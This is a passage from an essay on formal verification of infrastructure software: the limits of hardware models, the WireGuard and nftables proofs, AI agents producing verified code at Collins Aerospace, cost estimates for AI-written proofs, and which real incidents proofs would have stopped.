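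The repaired packet function from the first section returns if `2 + len > n`. An attacker could send many valid packets, so that the processor predicts the check will pass, and then send one with a false length. The processor may briefly read a byte past the end of the packet before it detects the wrong prediction and discards the instructions it ran. If one of those instructions uses the byte to choose an entry in a table, the processor loads that entry into the cache, and an attacker who can time memory accesses may work out the byte. The theorem that the function never reads outside the packet is still true of the model, because the model doesn't include instructions that the processor runs and then discards.

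Programmers can add an instruction that makes the processor wait for the check to finish, and researchers can include speculative execution in their models. Both approaches depend on knowing how a particular chip handles speculative execution, and manufacturers do not always publish those details in full.

Hardware faults break the model more directly. Suppose the program stores n = 3 in 16 bits and a fault flips the highest bit. The value becomes 32,771, and the check now lets the program read more than 32,000 bytes past the end of the packet. Trustworthy Systems' *The Proof* gives the example of a cosmic ray changing memory, and notes that ordinary testing doesn't protect against this either. Attackers can also cause faults. In a Rowhammer attack, a program reads some memory cells so often that bits flip in neighbouring ones. Error-correcting memory repairs many such faults, but not all.

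### One base for many programs

Leip argues that the checker and the machine model are one-time burdens, which become small when spread over many proofs. OSS-Verify supports this, since it used one RISC-V model and one Linux model for all its theorems. Shared components also get more scrutiny. Dozens of people have written checkers for Lean, but few would examine a checker that only one project used.

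How much of the trusted base proofs can share depends on what the theorem is about. The machine-code model behind DeepMind's Signal proofs could serve other programs for the same kind of processor, but it makes up less than a third of the lines those proofs take on trust. The rest are mostly about Signal and its cryptography. The connecting code in which Fonseca and colleagues found most of their bugs was also specific to each system. It was only a few hundred lines long, and their testing tools could detect 13 of the 16 bugs automatically.

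A mistake in a shared base can also affect every program that relies on it. The overflow in Lean's run-time system affected every version of Lean 4, not just the compression library. Checking the base once is not enough, because developers extend checkers, manufacturers release new chips and glibc changes the code it selects. Maintaining the base is still far less work than reviewing each program separately, but someone has to fund the maintenance for as long as the programs are in use.

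## From proved components to defended infrastructure

A proof about a program makes a power grid or water plant safer only if the operator runs the verified version and attackers would otherwise have exploited a flaw that the proof rules out. Someone also has to update the proof when the program changes. Network software is a sensible place to start, because anyone attacking a plant over a network has to send data through it.

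### WireGuard's handshake

WireGuard, part of the Linux kernel, creates virtual private networks (VPNs), which carry encrypted traffic between machines over a public network. Galois' *High Voltage* describes a project to verify the roughly 1,200 lines of C that carry out WireGuard's handshake, in which two machines agree on keys. Industrial control systems and private 5G networks use this code. A research centre at RAND, a US think tank, conceived and funded the project.

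At seL4's rate of half a person-day per line, 1,200 lines would take 600 person-days, or nearly three working years. HighVoltage aims to take days or weeks. Galois is working in Rocq with VST, an established set of tools for proofs about C, while its partner Math, Inc. attempts the same proof in Lean with newer tools. They want to prove that the code is memory-safe and follows the protocol's specification. If they fail, they plan to publish a detailed account of what stopped them. By early December 2026, they had announced neither a proof nor an account of failure.

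Researchers had already analysed WireGuard's design. WireGuard's *Formal Verification* lists a symbolic proof in Tamarin and several computational proofs. One computational proof covers a slightly different protocol, because WireGuard confirms a new key with its first packet of data, while the standard definition of a secure key exchange requires the handshake to finish before any data is sent. Anyone joining a proof about the code to a proof about the design will have to deal with such differences.

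The design proofs could not have revealed a bug that a fuzzer found in 2020, because the bug involved a table of handshakes in progress that exists in WireGuard's code but not in the design. One processor core could remove an entry from the table while another was replacing it, and the second core then followed a null pointer and crashed the kernel. HighVoltage's memory safety theorem should rule out crashes like this one, but only if its model lets several cores run at once.

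The theorem would not cover the software that many VPN products add for distributing keys. If that software gave a water plant an attacker's key, the verified handshake would set up a secure connection to the attacker.

### Firewalls and routers

Linux's firewall system, nftables, decides which packets a machine lets through. An administrator writes rules, and a program called nft compiles them into instructions for the kernel, so a firewall can misbehave even when its rules are right. Basis's AI-guided proof about an nftables compiler exposed two bugs. The natural theorem for such a compiler is that

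run(compile(R), p) = meaning(R, p)

for every set of rules R and every packet p.

An older bug shows what this theorem can rule out. The nft program can merge similar rules to save work. Sutter's patch *optimize: incorrect comparison for reject statement* (2026) corrects a test that was the wrong way round, so that nft treated two different ways of rejecting a packet as the same. Suppose the rules are:

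- port 22: reject with a TCP reset
- port 23: reject with an ICMP error

If nft merged the rules into one that sends a TCP reset for both ports, any packet to port 23 would be a counterexample to the theorem. The packet would still be blocked, but a bug that confused "accept" with "reject" would let it in.

The theorem does not cover the switch from one set of rules to another. Proxmox (2025), which makes server software, described in a message about a kernel fix how packets slipped through during an update although both the old and the new rules denied them. For example, if the old list of blocked addresses contains A and B and the new one contains A and C, a packet from A could still occasionally get in. This can happen even if the compiler translated both lists correctly. Ruling it out requires also proving that every packet gets the verdict of either the old rules or the new ones.

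Pereira, Klenze and colleagues went further with a router for SCION, an internet architecture designed for secure routing. They verified both the protocol and the existing code, which an independent team had written. They found attacks and bugs in both, which the developers confirmed. Their project is good evidence that verification can improve real network software that wasn't designed to be verified, at least with help from its developers.

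### Getting verified code into use

Much of the software in government and industry is written in old languages. *How Could Formal Verification Help with Cyber Resilience?* uses COBOL as its example. A proof needs a precise definition of what each statement in the language means, but every COBOL vendor added its own extensions. Researchers who attempted a definition in the 1990s said it covered only 40% of the language. Industrial controllers have a similar problem because manufacturers support different versions of their programming languages. Proofs about machine code avoid this problem if someone has modelled the controller's processor.

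Even good verified software may have few users. The same essay contrasts miTLS, a verified implementation of TLS that researchers developed over ten years, with the far more popular OpenSSL. Programs written for OpenSSL must be changed to use miTLS because the two libraries offer different functions.

Linux adopted verified code for Curve25519, the elliptic-curve method that WireGuard uses in its handshake. According to the Linux kernel's *crypto: curve25519* commit, the two verified versions were also the fastest available in C, which gave developers another reason to choose them. They edited the code to suit the kernel and tried to preserve what made it verified. But a proof about the original code may not hold for an edited copy, so someone would have to rerun the proof on the edited code to be sure.

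When a proof uncovers a bug in existing software, any fix needs the maintainers' approval. In 2026 Runtime Verification sent a patch for Linux's USB camera driver, then withdrew it because someone else had reported the problem ten days earlier with a better fix. The company reviewed that fix and noticed that the error could still occur in another way. A contributor to the driver asked the company to take on three further patches, which it posted in August. The review improved the result but took several people's time. Projects that find hundreds of bugs need volunteers to do a great deal of this work.

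An accepted fix can take a long time to reach users. The nftables project corrected the reversed test in March 2025. Sutter, who works at Red Hat, adapted the correction for an older version in July 2026. Oracle (2026) announced updated packages under the same ticket at the end of August, 17 months after the original correction. Proxmox found its own fix tricky to adapt because nftables had changed so much since the kernel version Proxmox used.

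Industrial equipment changes even more slowly. If a plant replaces its controllers evenly over 20 years and buys only verified ones starting today, three quarters of its controllers will still be unverified in five years.

### Certified development at Collins Aerospace

Some infrastructure software needs approval from a regulator or independent assessor, who will want to know which requirement each piece of code fulfils. In *Neuro-Symbolic Natural Language Requirements to Verified Implementations for Model-Based Systems Engineering*, Tahat, Hardin and colleagues (2026) point out that a language model's code comes with no record of this, and that the model may write different code the next time it is given the same requirements. They work at Collins Aerospace, which makes aircraft equipment, and DARPA funded their project.

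In one workflow, an agent translates each English requirement into a contract, which it attaches to a model of the system's parts. The contract includes the requirement's page number. The agent then writes the code, and verification tools check that the code satisfies its contract and that the contracts of connected parts are compatible. If a check fails, the agent receives the diagnosis and has a limited number of attempts to fix the problem.

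Tahat and colleagues tested the system on the thermostat of an incubator for newborn babies, an example from a US aviation handbook. The main rules, in simplified form, are:

- if temperature < low, then heat = on
- if temperature > high, then heat = off
- if low ≤ temperature ≤ high, then heat = previous heat

The last rule stops the heater from constantly switching on and off. Many pump controllers follow the same pattern. In English, the rule may say only that the setting "shall not be changed", which is easy to mistranslate because the contract needs a variable to store the previous setting. The researchers collected lessons like this into reusable instructions for the agent.

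Without these instructions, OpenAI's Codex read about 19 million tokens in 33 minutes without finishing one block of contracts. With them, it read 4.9 million tokens in 25 minutes and produced more than 40 contracts from 37 pages of requirements. The demonstration with the instructions also used a newer version of the model, which may explain part of the improvement.

In another run, the agent repaired about 17 type errors in the thermostat's code and got all of it verified in under 20 minutes. The run used 3.3 million tokens, about three million of them from a cache.

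Aviation rules already let developers submit proofs in place of some tests, so results like these could eventually count towards certification. But the incubator is a small public example, and the tools cannot check whether a contract matches the English requirement. The page numbers help an assessor compare the two. Collins presents the work as a proof of concept and plans to support Rust programs running on seL4 next.

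### Proofs that follow the code

A manufacturer that certifies a product will still have to change it, and a change can break the proof. Agents can do much of the repair, as they did for new versions of xv6. In *Machine-Generated, Machine-Checked Proofs for a Verified Compiler (Experience Report)*, Paraskevopoulou had an agent use a human-written proof about one compiler transformation as a template for a proof about a related one. This suggests that the first proof about a program may be the hardest to produce, though an expert guided the agent.

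The proofs also have to run often enough to catch a bad change before release. The Rust Foundation's *How the Rust Standard Library Verification Contest Scaled Past Manual Proof Engineering* describes thousands of proofs that run in continuous integration, the automatic checks a project performs on proposed changes. The contributors had to speed up compilation to make this practical.

Checking small devices' software is becoming faster too. *LAFVT* (Jorgensen, Chang and colleagues, 2026) used language models to prepare functions from RIOT, an operating system for devices such as sensors, for bounded model checking. This method examines every run of a program up to a fixed limit, such as a number of passes through a loop. The system cut the time for 192 functions from 288 hours to 30, or from 90 minutes per function to about nine. At that speed, developers could recheck the functions affected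 by each change. The method misses bugs that appear only beyond the limit, unless the tool also proves that the loop always stops within it.

### What the proofs might cost

A rough estimate can show whether verifying many infrastructure components is affordable. If N is the number of theorems and L is the number of lines in each proof, the cost of the language model is

cost = N × L × (r × a + w × b)

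Here r and w are the numbers of tokens that the agent rereads and writes for each finished line, and a and b are the prices of those tokens. The base case uses these values:

- N = 239 and L = 750,000, the number of entry points in OSS-Verify and the average length of their proofs.
- r = 138,000. For xv6, agents read 174.3 billion tokens and produced about 1.27 million lines.
- w = 200, a guess that allows for reasoning and failed drafts.
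- a = 50 cents and b = $25 per million tokens, Anthropic's prices for Claude Opus 4.6 in early 2026.

This comes to 7.4 cents per line, or about $55,500 per entry point and $13.3 million for all 239. If an expert costs $250,000 a year, seL4's 20 person-years would cost $5 million, enough to pay for about 90 entry points. The seL4 proof is much stronger, so the comparison shows only how many entry points the same money could cover with a basic guarantee.

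Several of the inputs could be badly wrong. Anthropic used about six billion output tokens to formalise Fermat's Last Theorem, 40 times as many as the base case allows for one entry point. *Formal Verification is Not Verifiable* (Keles, 2026) gives a billion lines for the OSS-Verify project, while Smith gives 180 million. The table changes one assumption at a time.

| Assumption | Cost per entry point | Cost of all 239 |
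|---|---|---|
| Base case | $55,500 | $13.3 million |
| Agents reread a tenth as many tokens | $8,900 | $2.1 million |
| Rereading costs ten cents per million tokens | $14,100 | $3.4 million |
| Each proof needs six billion written tokens | $202,000 | $48 million |
| The proofs total a billion lines | $310,000 | $74 million |
| Programs are ten times as large and proofs 100 times as long | $5.6 million | $1.3 billion |

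For programs of a given size, rereading matters most, since it makes up 93% of the base cost. Better tools could reduce it by showing agents only the relevant part of a proof. Across programs of different sizes, the size of the program matters more than anything else, if effort grows with its square as the limited evidence suggests. *How Could Formal Verification Help with Cyber Resilience?* uses seL4 to turn this into a formula for human effort:

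person-years = 20 × (n / 10,000)² / s

where n is the number of lines of code and s is the speed-up from AI. The essay takes 7,500 person-years, a 2008 estimate of the effort behind the whole Linux kernel, as the most that anyone could spend. That would pay for about 190,000 lines without AI. A hundredfold speed-up raises the limit only tenfold, to about 1.9 million lines, and Linux has about 40 million.

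The formula gives 8.7 person-years for a program the size of xv6. Two people using AI agents verified xv6 in less than one person-year. That implies a speed-up of about ten times, which is already at the top of the range the essay describes as most plausible for the next few years, though not all of the speed-up came from AI.

Dividing a system into parts could save even more work. By the same formula, a million-line program would take 200,000 person-years to verify without AI, while a hundred separate components of 10,000 lines each would take 2,000 in total. The connections between components must be simple to achieve this saving, because someone also has to prove that the components work together.

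The table leaves out the cost of staff time. At the same salary, the 100 person-days that the Signal proofs took would cost about $114,000, roughly twice the base cost of an entry point. For protocols and control systems, specification and modelling could easily cost more than the tokens. Tolmach and Klaus note that a formal model can serve as a reference for fuzzing and regression tests, so a team gets some value from the model even if it never finishes the proof.

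### Which failures a proof would have stopped

Real incidents show how much of this spending would go towards the right problem.

| Incident | Cause | Would a proof about code have stopped it? |
|---|---|---|
| Linux nf_tables flaw, 2026 | The kernel used memory it had already freed | Yes, a proof of memory safety |
| Colonial Pipeline, 2021 | A stolen password | No |
| Volt Typhoon, made public in 2023 | Intruders used legitimate tools and accounts, often after exploiting a flaw in a network device | Some of the break-ins, but not what followed |
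| CrowdStrike update, 2024 | A data file made a program read past the end of an array | Yes, a proof of memory safety for every data file |
| Linux firewall update, 2026 | A new kernel would not load firewall rules | Only a proof that valid rules always load |

The nf_tables flaw came from a single wrong exclamation mark, which means "not" in C. Slashdot's *High-Severity Vulnerability In Linux Caused By a Single Errant Character* reports that an ordinary user could exploit the flaw to take full control of a machine. The flaw was in the kernel's packet filter, so a component meant to block attackers could have helped one who already had access. An attempt to prove that the kernel never uses freed memory would have failed at this point in the code.

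At Colonial Pipeline, which carries fuel to the eastern United States, criminals logged in through an old VPN account that required only a password. They encrypted files on the company's business computers, and the company shut the pipeline down. Requiring a second form of identification would probably have made a difference, but a proof about WireGuard or any other VPN would not have, because the VPN software worked as its developers intended when it accepted a valid password.

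Volt Typhoon is a group of hackers that the United States links to the Chinese government. US agencies reported in 2024 that it had entered the networks of communications, energy, transport and water organisations, and had stayed in some of them for at least five years. Once inside, the group used stolen passwords and ordinary administrative programs, so its activity was hard to distinguish from an employee's normal work. Proving those programs correct would not have stopped it, because they were already working as intended. But the group often got in through flaws in routers, firewalls and VPN devices. In one confirmed case, it probably exploited a memory error in an unpatched firewall. Verified software on these devices would have blocked some of its ways in.

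The CrowdStrike failure resembled the packet example in the first section. A security program on Windows machines received a data file that made it try to read a 21st value from a list of 20. The error crashed about 8.5 million computers, and by one estimate, large companies lost about $5 billion. Proving the program memory-safe for every possible file would have exposed the missing check. Sending the file to a few machines first would also have prevented most of the damage, at much lower cost.

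A memory safety proof would not have caught a failure reported in February 2026, in which a new Linux kernel loaded none of a user's firewall rules (Genes Lists, 2026). Another user in the same discussion had solved a similar problem by removing a recent change that checked address ranges for overlaps. He guessed that the new check treated a closed range as open when a long list crossed the boundary between two chunks. A kernel can be memory-safe and still reject every list of addresses, so the specification must also require it to accept valid lists.

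### Physical systems and verified boundaries

Andrew Dickson objected in 2024 that physical systems are hard to model completely. To prove that a water tank never overflows, someone would have to model the pumps, valves and sensors and confirm that the real ones match the model. Suppose engineers prove that a controller signals the inlet valve to close whenever its sensor reads more than four metres. The tank can still overflow if the valve sticks, or if the sensor reads 3.9 metres when the water is at 4.5. Engineers can add a sticking valve to the model, but something else they left out may cause the next accident.

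This is a strong objection to any claim that a plant is provably safe, but a weaker one to proofs about software, because every copy of a program contains the same bytes and chip designers build processors to follow a written specification.

Defenders of the method can therefore reply that a plant doesn't need a complete model to benefit from a proof. They would isolate the dangerous equipment behind a few verified boundary components, as ARIA proposes for old systems. Imagine a gateway between a water company's office network and the controller that adds chlorine. Its theorem could be:

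if the gateway forwards a command to set the dose to v, then low ≤ v ≤ high

The theorem is only about messages, so it needs no model of pumps or chemistry. It remains true even if an intruder controls every computer in the office. HACMS tested the same strategy on its helicopter.

Dickson's objection still applies to the choice of limits. Whether the highest permitted dose is safe depends on the water, the pipes and the people drinking the water, and engineers have to settle that with measurements and safety margins. An intruder could also stay within the limits but switch the dose between low and high every second until the pump wears out. A rule about how often the dose may change would prevent this, but someone has to think of including it.

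Boundary components are also more economical to verify because they can be small. One group of researchers verified a network address translator together with the software underneath it. That software had about 90,000 lines, but they had to verify only the small fraction that the translator used. Keles also expects engineers to build systems around a few verifiable components, although he says that the label "formally verified" does not give him much confidence in a system.

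A verified gateway might have helped Colonial Pipeline after the password theft. Good evidence that nothing on the business network could send commands to the pumps would have given the company a stronger case for keeping the pipeline running, though it would have had to do so without its business computers. A group like Volt Typhoon could still use a stolen operator account to send harmful commands within the permitted range, or bypass the gateway and send any command through a maintenance modem that a contractor had connected directly to the controller. Plant staff would still have to find and remove such connections.
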